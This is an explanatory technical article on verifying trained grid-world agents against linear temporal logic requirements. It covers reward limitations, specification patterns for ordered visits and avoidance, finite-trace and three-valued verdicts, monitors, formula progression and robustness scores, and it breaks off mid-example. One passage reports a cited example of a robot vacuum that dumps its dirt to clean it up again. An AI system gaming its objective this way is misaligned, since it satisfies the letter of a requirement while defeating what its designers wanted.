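# Checking trained agents in grid worlds against temporal-logic requirements to avoid regions and visit goals in order

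## What is being checked, and what does a temporal-logic requirement say?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events, such as plus one for reaching a goal. Much of the basic work uses grid worlds, environments made of cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time. Grid worlds are simple enough that a person can follow every step and a computer can often work through every possibility, so they are convenient for testing ways to check what an agent has learned.

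The checks concern requirements like "go to A before you go to B, and never enter these cells". Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for writing such requirements. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed the best known of them, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for proving programs correct. In *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for agents that follow LTL instructions, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason for using such a language, which is that a formula has one exact meaning and so avoids the ambiguity that natural language can have.

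### The grid and two ways across it

The standard model of a grid world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. That chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Randomness in a grid world usually means that the agent sometimes slips. In *Frozen Lake*, a practice environment from the widely used Gymnasium software library, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 sheet of ice with holes in it. By default, it moves in the intended direction one time in three and otherwise slides to one side or the other. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) uses a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent can only choose which diagonal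 to favor. Away from the walls, the action "upper right" moves it right or up, with probability 0.4 each, and leaves it in place with probability 0.2.

The running example is gentler. It is 5 cells wide and 3 high:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | | |
| Row 2 | start | | A | | B |
| Row 1 | | H | H | H | |

Cells are written (column, row), with row 1 at the bottom. The agent starts at (1,2). Region A is the cell (3,2), region B is (5,2), and the forbidden cells H are (2,1), (3,1) and (4,1). A move east fails with probability 0.05, in which case the agent lands one cell south of where it stood. Moves in other directions always succeed. The layout resembles Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a 4 × 12 grid adapted from a textbook example, in which a cliff fills the bottom row between the start and the goal.

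A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. It is usually a trained neural network, but two policies written by hand are enough here.

The short route goes east four times along the middle row, through A to B. If the first move slips, the agent lands safely on (1,1), steps back north and tries again. A slip on any of the other three moves puts it in H.

The long route stays farther from the region to avoid. The agent goes up to the top row, east twice, down into A, back up, east twice more and down into B. This takes 8 moves if the agent never slips. If it slips on the top row, it ends up in the middle row and returns to the top row before going east again.

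On the long route, the agent at (3,3) should go south if it has not yet been to A and east if it has, so its cell alone does not determine the correct action. Sadigh and colleagues allow for this by defining a policy as a function of the whole history of states. The policy their algorithm learned could also take different actions in the same cell, depending on how far the task had progressed.

Fixing the policy leaves randomness in the environment as the only source of uncertainty. The result is a random process that moves from state to state, called the induced Markov chain.

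### Why the reward total is not enough

One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The usual score for a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, but in most cases that sum doesn't show whether the run followed the rules.

Suppose the example grid gives a reward of +1 for entering A, +1 for entering B and −1 for entering a forbidden cell. A run that visits A and then B scores 2, and so does a run that visits B and then A, because the sum doesn't depend on order. A run that visits A, enters one forbidden cell and then reaches B scores 1, the same as a run that visits only A.

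In the standard environments, too, the total reward doesn't always show whether the agent stayed safe. *Frozen Lake* gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including falling into a hole, so a total of zero can mean that the agent fell in or that it wandered safely until the 100-step limit. *Cliff Walking* gives −1 per step and −100 for stepping off the cliff, which sends the agent back to the start. The shortest safe path takes 13 moves. An agent that steps off the cliff on its first move and then follows that path totals −113, the same as an agent that takes 113 moves without falling.

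Choosing better rewards fixes some of these cases, but not all. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) give a small MDP in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* where the task is to reach a goal without touching a bad state. Action 1 always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Action 2 reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, and with probability p gets stuck in a bad state forever. Action 1 never succeeds at the task, so action 2 is the right choice for any p below 1.

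Now let the goal pay 1, let each step in a bad state cost r, and let every step of delay shrink a reward by a factor of 0.8. Action 1 is then worth 0.64 − 0.8r. Action 2 is worth 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr, where the 4 is the sum 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, for the endless stay in the trap. Action 2 comes out ahead only if

r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p.

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the bracket is negative, so no penalty works; one would have to reward the agent for entering bad states. This happens because the discounted sum depends on how often the agent is expected to be in bad states, whereas the task depends only on whether it ever enters one. Ending the run at the first bad state would make penalties work again, but it would change the environment. Littman and colleagues instead add a bit of memory to the state, so that the reward can depend on whether the agent has already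 entered a bad state.

Other MDPs have this difficulty too. A Markov reward function depends only on the present step, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are rankings of trajectories that no such function can express. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that LTL formulas and Markov rewards can each induce some rankings of policies that the other cannot. For example, a formula only sorts runs into satisfied and violated, so in a world without chance it cannot rank three fixed plans as good, middling and bad, as three reward values can.

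A requirement to visit goals in order and avoid certain regions calls for a yes-or-no answer. Guo and colleagues set the default reward in their benchmark to zero. Users can add rewards that help with training, but the evaluation measures whether runs satisfied the temporal-logic formula.

### From a run to a trace

An LTL formula is built from propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, rather than from cells. The running example has three propositions: a ("the agent is in A"), b ("the agent is in B") and h ("the agent is in a forbidden cell"). A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in that state. For example, L(3,2) = {a}, L(5,2) = {b}, L(2,1) = {h}, and L(1,2) = ∅, the empty set. Applying L to each state of a trajectory in turn gives the trace.

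When nothing slips, the short route has the trace

∅ ∅ {a} ∅ {b}

and the long route has the trace

∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ {a} ∅ ∅ ∅ {b}.

If the short route slips on its third move, just after reaching A, the trace begins ∅ ∅ {a} {h}.

Propositions can describe more than the agent's position. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates LTL with an office building drawn as a grid world, where one proposition is that the conference room is busy. The agent must stay out of that room whenever the proposition is true.

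The choice of propositions limits what a formula can express. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) points out that a formula can refer to what happens in the environment only through labels. In the example grid, (1,1) and (1,3) both carry the empty label, so no formula over a, b and h can forbid the agent to step on one of them and allow it to step on the other.

Definitions of a trace differ. The traces above have one set of labels per step, as in the definitions that Guo and colleagues and Bacchiani use. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, start a new set only when the labels change, which gives the two routes the same trace, ∅ {a} ∅ {b}.

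### The four operators

LTL combines propositions using the ordinary connectives, such as ¬ (not) and ∧ (and), and four operators about time. The table shows each operator applied to the example's propositions, with short complete traces.

| Formula | Reading | Satisfied by | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬h | always: at every step the agent is outside H | ∅ ∅ {a} | ∅ {h} {a} |
| F b | eventually: at this step or a later one the agent is in B | ∅ ∅ {b} | ∅ {a} ∅ |
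| X a | next: one step from now the agent is in A | ∅ {a} ∅ | {a} ∅ ∅ |
| ¬b U a | until: the agent reaches A, and is outside B at every step before that | ∅ {a} {b} | ∅ {b} {a} |

The exact definitions go position by position. Let i be a position in the trace, and let φ and ψ be formulas.

- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- F φ holds at i if φ holds at some position j ≥ i.
- G φ holds at i if φ holds at every position j ≥ i.
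- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first position. Tumova and colleagues take only X and U as basic because the other two operators can be defined from them. F φ is "true U φ", and G φ is ¬F¬φ, which means that φ is never false.

The LTL until operator, U, is easy to misread because, unlike the everyday word, it requires the event after it to happen. The trace ∅ ∅ ∅ therefore violates ¬b U a, even though an agent that never goes anywhere seems to obey the instruction "Stay out of B until you have been to A."

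Pnueli's logic is defined over infinite traces, but runs in a grid world normally stop. Bacchiani uses the finite-trace version, in which F and G cover only the remaining positions and X φ is false at the last position because nothing comes next. If a run ends in B and we extend it to an infinite trace by assuming the agent stays there forever, the example's requirement gets the same verdict under both versions.

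That requirement is

G¬h ∧ (¬b U a) ∧ F b.

The formula requires that the agent never enter a forbidden cell, stay out of B until it has reached A, and eventually reach B. Without F b, an agent could satisfy the formula by walking to A and stopping there. Without ¬b U a, it could visit B first or skip A. (There are other ways to write an order as a formula, and not all are equivalent.) Both routes satisfy the requirement if no move slips. The run that begins ∅ ∅ {a} {h} violates it at the fourth position, regardless of what the agent does afterwards.

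### Three different questions

"Does the agent meet the requirement?" can now mean several things. One is whether a particular run satisfied the formula, which we can check from the trace alone, without knowing anything about the policy or the slipping.

The question may instead be how likely the policy is to produce a run that satisfies the formula. Guo and colleagues define this satisfaction probability as the expected value of a quantity that is 1 when the run satisfies the formula and 0 when it does not. A single clean run of the short route is weak evidence of this probability, because the slips that matter are rare. Trained policies are even harder to judge from a few runs. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note that a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. Small errors can therefore add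 up, and a policy that looks sound at each step can still break a safety rule over a long run. They argue that testing alone cannot rule out such failures.

Marzari and colleagues' definition for LTL is stricter than a probability, because a policy violates the formula if even one possible trajectory does. Both routes fail by that standard. The agent can slip into H on the short route, and on the long route it could in principle slip on every move east forever and never reach B, although the probability of that is zero. Sadigh and colleagues had the same problem in their grid, where every action might leave the agent in place, and they required satisfaction with probability one instead. When the environment involves chance, a probability seems the more useful answer.

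Neither a trace nor a probability can show whether the formula captures what its writers wanted. Engineers treat that question as part of validation, which they distinguish from verification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as giving grounds or guarantees that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). It defines validation as making sure that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people concerned ("did I build the right system?").

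Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a system can pass verification and still not do what people want. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements". The assumptions may be false in the real world, for example if the floor is more slippery than the assumed 0.05. The requirement itself may also be wrong. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. They argue that one cannot verify the requirement itself, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to prove it against.

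The running example could have this kind of gap, because the proposition a is true as soon as the agent is in A. The people who wrote the requirement might also have wanted the agent to pick up an item there. On a run without slips, both routes would satisfy the formula even though the agent reached B without the item.

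## How are "never enter" and "in this order" written as formulas?

The instruction "The robot shall visit the kitchen and the office" doesn't specify which room comes first. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) use it in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* to show how easily the intended order can be lost when an instruction is translated into a formula. If the kitchen has to come first, an expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which means that the robot is in the kitchen at some point and in the office then or later. But a robot that goes to the office, then to the kitchen and then back to the office also satisfies that formula.

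Menghi and colleagues compiled a catalog of 22 patterns so that engineers could reuse solutions to such problems. Each pattern pairs a common kind of instruction with a formula. They based the catalog on 245 instructions from robotics papers published between 2013 and 2017. The patterns below concern order and avoidance. Here l₁ to lₙ are propositions for being in each location, p and c stand for any event, and c → ψ means that if c holds, so does ψ.

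| Pattern | Formula |
|---|---|
| Visit | F l₁ ∧ F l₂ ∧ … ∧ F lₙ |
| Sequenced visit | F(l₁ ∧ F(l₂ ∧ … F(lₙ))) |
| Ordered visit | the sequenced visit, plus (¬lᵢ₊₁) U lᵢ for each i from 1 to n − 1 |
| Strict ordered visit | the ordered visit, plus (¬lᵢ) U (lᵢ ∧ X(¬lᵢ U lᵢ₊₁)) for each i from 1 to n − 1 |
| Global avoidance | G(¬l₁) |
| Past avoidance | (¬l₁) U p |
| Future avoidance | G(c → G(¬l₁)) |

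### Four formulas for A and B

With only the two regions of the example grid, the ordered visit becomes F(a ∧ F b) ∧ (¬b U a). This is equivalent to (¬b U a) ∧ F b, the form in the running example, because an agent that stays out of B until it reaches A has always visited A before any visit to B. When ¬b U a holds, F(a ∧ F b) therefore requires no more than F b.

The next table shows which visit sequences satisfy each formula. A-A-B means two visits to A, with other cells in between, and then one to B.

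| Visits | F a ∧ F b | F(a ∧ F b) | (¬b U a) ∧ F b | Strict ordered visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B-A-B | yes | yes | no | no |
| A-A-B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B-A | yes | no | no | no |

The formula F a ∧ F b requires visits to A and B in either order. F(a ∧ F b) requires a visit to B after a visit to A, so the sequence B-A fails. B-A-B passes because the formula places no condition on what happens before A. In the example grid, an agent could follow the top row to B, walk west to A and return to B, and still satisfy F(a ∧ F b).

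The part ¬b U a requires the agent to stay out of B until it reaches A. If the agent enters B first, nothing it does later can satisfy this part.

The strict pattern also restricts repeat visits to A. For two regions, it adds the condition ¬a U (a ∧ X(¬a U b)), which requires the agent to stay out of A from the step after it first enters A until it reaches B. The agent may return to A after reaching B, so A-B-A satisfies all four formulas.

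An agent can break the strict pattern by accident. On the long route, it moves north from A to (3,3) and then east. If the move east slips, the agent lands in A again. This happens in one run in twenty, and the run violates the strict pattern even though the agent then reaches B safely.

The agent can even fail without leaving A, because X refers to the next step and not to the next visit. If it spends two steps in A, the trace contains {a} {a}, and the second step counts as a return. In the grid of Sadigh and colleagues, where any action might leave the agent in place, this would happen often. For a related patrolling pattern, Menghi and colleagues give a variant whose condition applies only at the step when the robot leaves the location. The same idea for a single visit gives

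¬a U (a ∧ (a U (¬a U b))),

which lets the agent rest in A but not come back before B. The problem also disappears under Tumova and colleagues' definition of a trace, which ignores repeated labels.

Patterns that limit the number of visits have the same weakness. "Visit A at most twice" becomes ¬F(a ∧ X F(a ∧ X F a)), and an agent that rests in A for three steps violates it on its first visit.

### Avoiding H always, or only until the task is done

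The running example uses global avoidance, G ¬h. A weaker ban, ¬h U b, keeps the agent out of H only until it reaches B. Littman and colleagues use both forms for standard reinforcement-learning tasks. For balancing a pole on a cart, they require the agent always to avoid dropping the pole. For a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and a bad cell, they require it to avoid the bad cell on the way to the goal. (They write □ for G and ◇ for F, as many papers do.)

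Suppose the agent reaches B by way of A, steps south to (5,1) and then goes west into H. The trace is

∅ ∅ {a} ∅ {b} ∅ {h}.

An agent that enters the forbidden region only after reaching B satisfies ¬h U b but violates G ¬h. An agent that never leaves the start satisfies G ¬h but violates ¬h U b because it never reaches B. If runs end as soon as they reach B, the two formulas agree on every run that reaches B, so the choice between them matters only for runs that don't.

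Future avoidance bans a region once an event occurs. G(a → G ¬h) allows the agent to cross H on its way to A, but not once it has reached A. A run that never reaches A satisfies the formula trivially. G(a → G ¬a) bans A entirely, not just returning to it, because G includes the present step and an agent in A therefore already violates the formula. The ban on returning is G(a → X G ¬a), which again counts staying in A for a second step as a return.

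The catalog's English example of past avoidance does not quite match its formula. In the example, if a robot enters l₁, it must not have visited l₂ before. A robot that never enters l₁ obeys that instruction but violates the formula, ¬l₂ U l₁. The "weak until" operator W would come closer. φ W ψ is like φ U ψ, except that it also holds if φ stays true forever and ψ never happens.

### How the authors tested the catalog

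Menghi and colleagues first checked each LTL formula against an ω-regular expression, which also defines a set of infinite traces exactly. They wrote the expression from the pattern's English description, then used a program called SPOT to convert the formula into the same kind of expression. The two expressions matched for every pattern.

Both descriptions could still share a mistake, so they also tested the formulas on twelve random 4 × 4 grids with four blocked cells each. They generated ten missions, each combining a movement pattern, an avoidance pattern and a pattern for reacting to events. For each mission and grid, they used the model checker NuSMV to check whether every path violates the mission formula. A counterexample is a path that carries out the mission, so it can serve as a plan. NuSMV found plans in 25 of the 120 cases. They ran these plans in a simulator, compared the robot's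 behavior with the English description and found no errors.

This is decent evidence that the formulas mean what their authors thought they meant. It is weaker evidence of how other people would read the English, because the same team wrote the descriptions and judged the results. The mismatch in past avoidance also suggests that the comparison could miss things.

Their work shows that real instructions leave a lot of room for interpretation. Two authors separately translated 436 instructions, nearly all from existing robot applications, into patterns. They judged 66 impossible to express with the catalog and 102 ambiguous. Of the remaining 268, which neither had called ambiguous, they chose the same patterns for only 112. Avoidance was common, with 60 uses of past avoidance, 48 of future and 25 of global. Sequenced and ordered visits came up once each.

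### When one cell has two labels

Regions can overlap. Menghi and colleagues allow this so that a robot can be in an area and in part of that area at the same time. In some versions of the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, the regions move and can overlap for a while, then separate.

Suppose one cell belongs to both A and B. A single step there, with labels {a, b}, satisfies F a ∧ F b, F(a ∧ F b) and even (¬b U a) ∧ F b. The last one holds because ¬b need not be true at the step where a becomes true. To require a visit to B at a later step than A, one can write

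(¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)) ∧ F b.

Menghi and colleagues instead suggest a separate constraint, which here would be G ¬(a ∧ b). This requirement is stronger because any step into the shared cell violates it.

Under the strict pattern, a run that ends on its first step in the shared cell fails, because the pattern requires B at some later step. If the agent stays there for one more step, the run passes.

Overlap also matters for avoidance. If part of B lies inside H, an agent that steps straight into that part satisfies ¬h U b but violates G ¬h, because it is standing in a forbidden cell.

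### Chains of three or more goals

With a third region C, the sequenced visit is F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)). The ordered visit adds ¬b U a and ¬c U b, and the whole simplifies to

(¬b U a) ∧ (¬c U b) ∧ F c.

Even the strict pattern only limits returns to a region until the next one in the chain, so A-B-A-C satisfies it.

Nested reach-avoid formulas give each stage of a chain its own list of things to avoid. Guo and colleagues use them in LetterWorld, a grid in which each of 12 letters appears in two random cells. In one of their formulas,

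¬(a ∨ b) U (c ∧ (¬(d ∨ e) U f)),

The symbol ∨ means "or", and the propositions are letters, unrelated to the regions of the example grid. The agent must reach c without touching a or b, then reach f without touching d or e. If a stage has nothing to avoid, F replaces the until operator. The harder formulas in the benchmark chain five goals this way.

These formulas allow the agent to visit f before c, as long as it reaches f again after c. For c and f, they therefore specify a sequenced visit rather than an ordered one. Adding f to the first list of letters to avoid would enforce the order.

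Visiting d after c does not always violate the formula either. The trace {c} {d} {c} {f} satisfies it because the until can be fulfilled at the second visit to c. The agent can therefore go back to c and start the stage again. Adding c to the first list prevents this, because then only the first visit to c counts.

The running example also has a nested version:

(¬h ∧ ¬b) U (a ∧ (¬h U b)).

It requires A before B and bans H until the agent reaches B. After that, the ban lapses.

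### Adding a time limit

F b sets no deadline. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) point out that designers tend to read such a formula as if the wait had some limit, even when they haven't stated it. LTL can express a short deadline with X. For example, "reach B within two steps" is b ∨ X b ∨ X X b. This gets clumsy for longer deadlines. Signal temporal logic (STL), a related language for measured quantities, instead attaches the time interval to the operator, as in F[0,2] b.

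A deadline can change which policy looks better. F[0,6] b rules out the long route, which takes at least 8 moves, and leaves the short route along the edge of H. Under F[0,8] b, the long route succeeds only if none of its four moves east slips.

The catalog leaves out explicit time limits. Littman and colleagues offer a compromise in which each operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. The deadline is then random, and a learning agent doesn't need extra states to count time steps.

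### Safe and co-safe requirements

A finite run can permanently violate some requirements and permanently satisfy some. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines this using prefixes, the finite beginnings of infinite traces. Every infinite continuation of a bad prefix violates the formula, and every infinite continuation of a good prefix satisfies it.

- A formula is safe if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix.
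- A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix.

Negating a safe formula gives a co-safe one, and vice versa. Some authors call co-safe formulas "guarantee" formulas.

| Formula | Example of a bad prefix | Example of a good prefix | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬h | ∅ {h} | none | safe |
| G(a → G ¬h) | {a} {h} | none | safe |
| F(a ∧ F b) | none | {a} {b} | co-safe |
| (¬b U a) ∧ F b | ∅ {b} | {a} {b} | co-safe |
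| ¬h U b | ∅ {h} | ∅ {b} | co-safe |
| F[0,2] b | ∅ ∅ ∅ | ∅ {b} | both |
| G ¬h ∧ (¬b U a) ∧ F b | ∅ {h} | none | neither |
| G F a | none | none | neither |

A formula is a safety property only if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. An agent breaks (¬b U a) ∧ F b for good by entering B before A, but it can also violate the formula by wandering forever without completing the visits, and no finite part of that run proves the violation. If the visits have a deadline, the violation is certain once the deadline passes. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a requirement for something good to happen within a set time has many of the characteristics of safety.

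For many formulas, the operators show whether the formula is safe or co-safe. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) describes a test that first moves every negation inward so that it applies only to single propositions. The formula is safe if the result contains no until, and co-safe if it contains no release. Release is the counterpart of until, and φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the step where φ first holds, or forever if φ never does. For this test, F counts as an until and G as a release. The strict ordered visit contains no release, so it is co-safe.

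The test can't show that a formula falls outside a class. For example, (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b contains both U and G but is a safety formula, because an agent can violate it only by entering B before A.

G F a requires the agent to visit A infinitely often, and no finite run can show whether it is satisfied or violated. Guo and colleagues include such tasks in LetterWorld, combined with a ban on certain letters. They report how often runs broke the ban and how often the other runs reached the states that count as progress, but they give no success rate for these tasks.

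The running example is neither safe nor co-safe, because it combines a permanent ban with a goal. This can cause problems in training when the reward depends on satisfying the formula. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains agents to follow LTL instructions by giving a reward of +1 as soon as the agent has satisfied the formula and −1 as soon as it has violated it. One example task is to reach a red square and then a green one without ever touching blue. Over infinite traces, an agent that does this perfectly never receives the +1, since it might still touch blue later. The scheme works for co-safe formulas and for the finite-trace version of LTL, where the formula is either true or false once the run ends. With the nested version of the running example, the agent would receive the +1 on reaching B.

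## How is one recorded trajectory judged against a formula?

Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces, but a recorded run is finite. An evaluator can treat the run as complete or as the start of a longer run whose remainder is unknown, and this choice can change the verdict.

### Treating the run as complete

In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) examine LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, in which no operator refers to any position after the last.

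Some formulas change meaning when the trace is finite. On an endless trace, G F a requires the agent to visit A infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires a visit to A at or after every position, including the last, so it holds exactly when the run ends in A. An agent can therefore visit A fifty times and fail because it stops one cell away, or pass by entering A for the first time on its final step. F G a, which on an endless trace requires the agent to eventually stay in A forever, reduces to the same condition on a finite one.

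The next operator, X, can also cause trouble. The formula G(a → X G ¬a) forbids the agent from returning to A. In LTLf, a run that ends on its first step in A violates this formula, because X requires a next step. The usual fix is to replace X with a "weak next" operator, which is always true at the last step of a trace.

The running example, G¬h ∧ (¬b U a) ∧ F b, has neither problem.

### A third verdict for a run that might continue

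Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, instead treat the trace so far as a prefix of an infinite one, because they want to check a system while it is running. The verdict is "satisfied" if the formula holds however the trace continues (a good prefix), "violated" if it fails however the trace continues (a bad prefix), and "undecided" otherwise.

Their example is a program that must not start any parallel threads until it has finished initializing, a requirement with the same form as ¬b U a. Before either event happens, "violated" would be a false alarm and "satisfied" would be premature, so they argue that two verdicts are not enough.

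Suppose a time limit stops the long route after five cells, just as the agent reaches A. The trace is ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ {a}, and the two approaches disagree about most of the requirement:

| Formula | LTLf | Three-valued |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬h | satisfied | undecided |
| ¬b U a | satisfied | satisfied |
| F b | violated | undecided |
| the whole requirement | violated | undecided |

Both columns are correct, since one records that the agent did not complete the task in the time it had, and the other that the run doesn't show whether it would have with more time.

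*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) combines the two. It requires verdicts to be impartial, meaning never final while some continuation could overturn them, and anticipatory, meaning final as soon as all continuations agree. No logic with only two verdicts can be impartial. The paper keeps the final verdicts and splits "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", according to the finite-trace verdict on the run so far. In the example above, the formula is presumably violated on the truncated run and presumably satisfied on the full long route.

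### The monitor for the running example

A monitor is a small state machine that reads the trace one label set at a time. The one for the running example has four states. It begins in "nothing visited", and each label set moves it according to this table:

| Current state | ∅ | {a} | {b} | {h} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing visited | nothing visited | A visited | violated | violated |
| A visited | A visited | A visited | both visited in order | violated |
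| both visited in order | both visited in order | both visited in order | both visited in order | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

If the regions overlapped, the table would need more columns. For example, a step labelled {a, b} would move the monitor from "nothing visited" to "both visited in order", because this formula lets one step count for both regions.

On the long route, the monitor goes through these states:

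| Cell | Label set | State after reading it | LTLf verdict if the run stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | ∅ | nothing visited | violated |
| (1,3) | ∅ | nothing visited | violated |
| (2,3) | ∅ | nothing visited | violated |
| (3,3) | ∅ | nothing visited | violated |
| (3,2) | {a} | A visited | violated |
| (3,3) | ∅ | A visited | violated |
| (4,3) | ∅ | A visited | violated |
| (5,3) | ∅ | A visited | violated |
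| (5,2) | {b} | both visited in order | satisfied |

The three-valued verdict is "undecided" in every row. The monitor also distinguishes the two visits to (3,3).

Now suppose the agent follows the top row to (5,3) and then steps down into B. The first six label sets are empty, so the monitor stays in "nothing visited". The seventh is {b}, which moves it to "violated". If the agent then walks west to A and returns to B, the monitor reads ∅ {a} ∅ {b} and stays in "violated". No label set leads out of that state, so the tester can stop the run at the seventh cell without affecting the verdict on the formula.

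Three states are enough for the three-valued verdict alone. From "A visited" and "both visited in order", only a step into H can change the verdict, so these two states can be merged. The fourth state is needed to determine whether the run has succeeded if it stops now.

Bauer and colleagues give an automatic construction for arbitrary formulas. It builds two automata that read endless traces, one accepting the traces that satisfy the formula and the other accepting those that violate it. It then removes every state from which no endless trace can be accepted. A finite trace has permanently violated the formula if it leads to no remaining state in the first automaton, and has permanently satisfied it if it leads to no remaining state in the second. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Their program avoids the second exponential by computing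 the monitor's states during the run, only when they are needed. For requirements as short as the running example, this growth matters little, and each monitoring step takes one table lookup.

### Rewriting the formula after each step

Formula progression does the same job without a table. After each step, one rewrites the formula so that it states what the rest of the run still has to do. Vaezipoor and colleagues use progression to tell their agent which part of its instruction remains. For the operators in the running example, the rules are:

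- A proposition becomes true if it is in the current label set and false if it is not.
- G φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∧ G φ.
- F φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∨ F φ.
- φ U ψ becomes (ψ rewritten) ∨ ((φ rewritten) ∧ φ U ψ).

One rewrites the parts of a conjunction or negation separately and then simplifies.

For the formula ¬b U a, the empty label set makes a false and ¬b true, so the result is false ∨ (true ∧ ¬b U a), which simplifies to the original formula. With {a}, the left side of the disjunction becomes true, and so does the whole formula. With {b}, both sides become false, so the formula is false.

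On the long route, progression therefore gives:

| Cells read | What remains to be satisfied |
|---|---|
| first four | G¬h ∧ (¬b U a) ∧ F b |
| fifth to eighth | G¬h ∧ F b |
| ninth | G¬h |

In the run that reaches B first, the formula becomes false at the seventh cell. The four possible formulas, including "false", correspond one-to-one with the monitor's four states.

Progression is convenient when an agent must follow many different instructions, because it doesn't require building a monitor for each one in advance. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses it in a Minecraft-like grid where the agent must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava. Each time the agent reaches the next item, progression removes the corresponding layer of the nested formula.

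Progression can be slow to detect a contradiction if it uses only simple simplifications. Suppose someone requires F b and, by mistake, also G¬b. No trace can satisfy both, so the three-valued verdict is "violated" before the agent has moved. Progression, however, leaves F b ∧ G¬b unchanged while the agent stays out of B.

### Why "never" is not settled while the run goes on

At the end of the long route, G¬h still has to be satisfied. It stays the same after another label set without h and becomes false after one with h. It never becomes true, because a later step could always enter H.

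The three-valued verdict accounts for every conceivable continuation, including those that are impossible in the grid. If a door locked behind the agent and cut it off from H forever, the verdict would still be "undecided", because the monitor receives only the labels and no information about the grid.

"Undecided" is still informative here, since a violation would show up immediately. For G F a, the verdict is "undecided" whatever the agent does, so it carries no information. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) handles such formulas by tracking a second formula alongside the main one, which for G F a would be F a. Each time the agent reaches A, F a becomes true, the system records a signal, and F a starts again. An endless run satisfies G F a if it produces infinitely many signals. The signals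 can be used to reward a learning agent, but they don't give a final verdict on a finite run.

A monitor can report a final "satisfied" for an avoidance requirement only if the requirement is changed, and the simplest change is to limit the number of steps it covers. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, require a robot to reach its goal within a set number of steps and to avoid obstacles during those steps. In the running example, G[0,8] ¬h would cover exactly the nine cells of the long route, and the monitor could report "satisfied" at the ninth.

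A monitor can also rely on assumptions about the system. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain of unknown size. Based on the states seen so far, the monitor always gives a verdict of true or false, with a numerical confidence level. The verdict can change as the run continues.

### Scoring how narrowly a run passed

A yes-or-no verdict treats a near miss and a disaster alike. STL, the logic for measured quantities, can make finer distinctions because its basic statements are inequalities such as p(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state. Each formula gets a score, called its robustness, by the following rules, which *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) sets out:

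- The inequality p(x) ≥ 0 scores p(x).
- Negation reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
- G takes the lowest score in its time window. F takes the highest.

A positive score means that the run satisfied the formula, and a negative score means that it violated it. A score of zero can mean either. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) describes the size of the score as a safety margin. The measured values would have to shift by at least that much to change the verdict.

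To apply this to the grid, let d be the number of horizontal and vertical moves from the agent's cell to the nearest forbidden cell. The agent is outside H when d − 0.5 ≥ 0.

| Run | d at each cell | Score for "always outside H" |
|---|---|---|
| short route | 2 1 1 1 2 | 0.5 |
| short route, slipping just after A | 2 1 1 0 | −0.5 |
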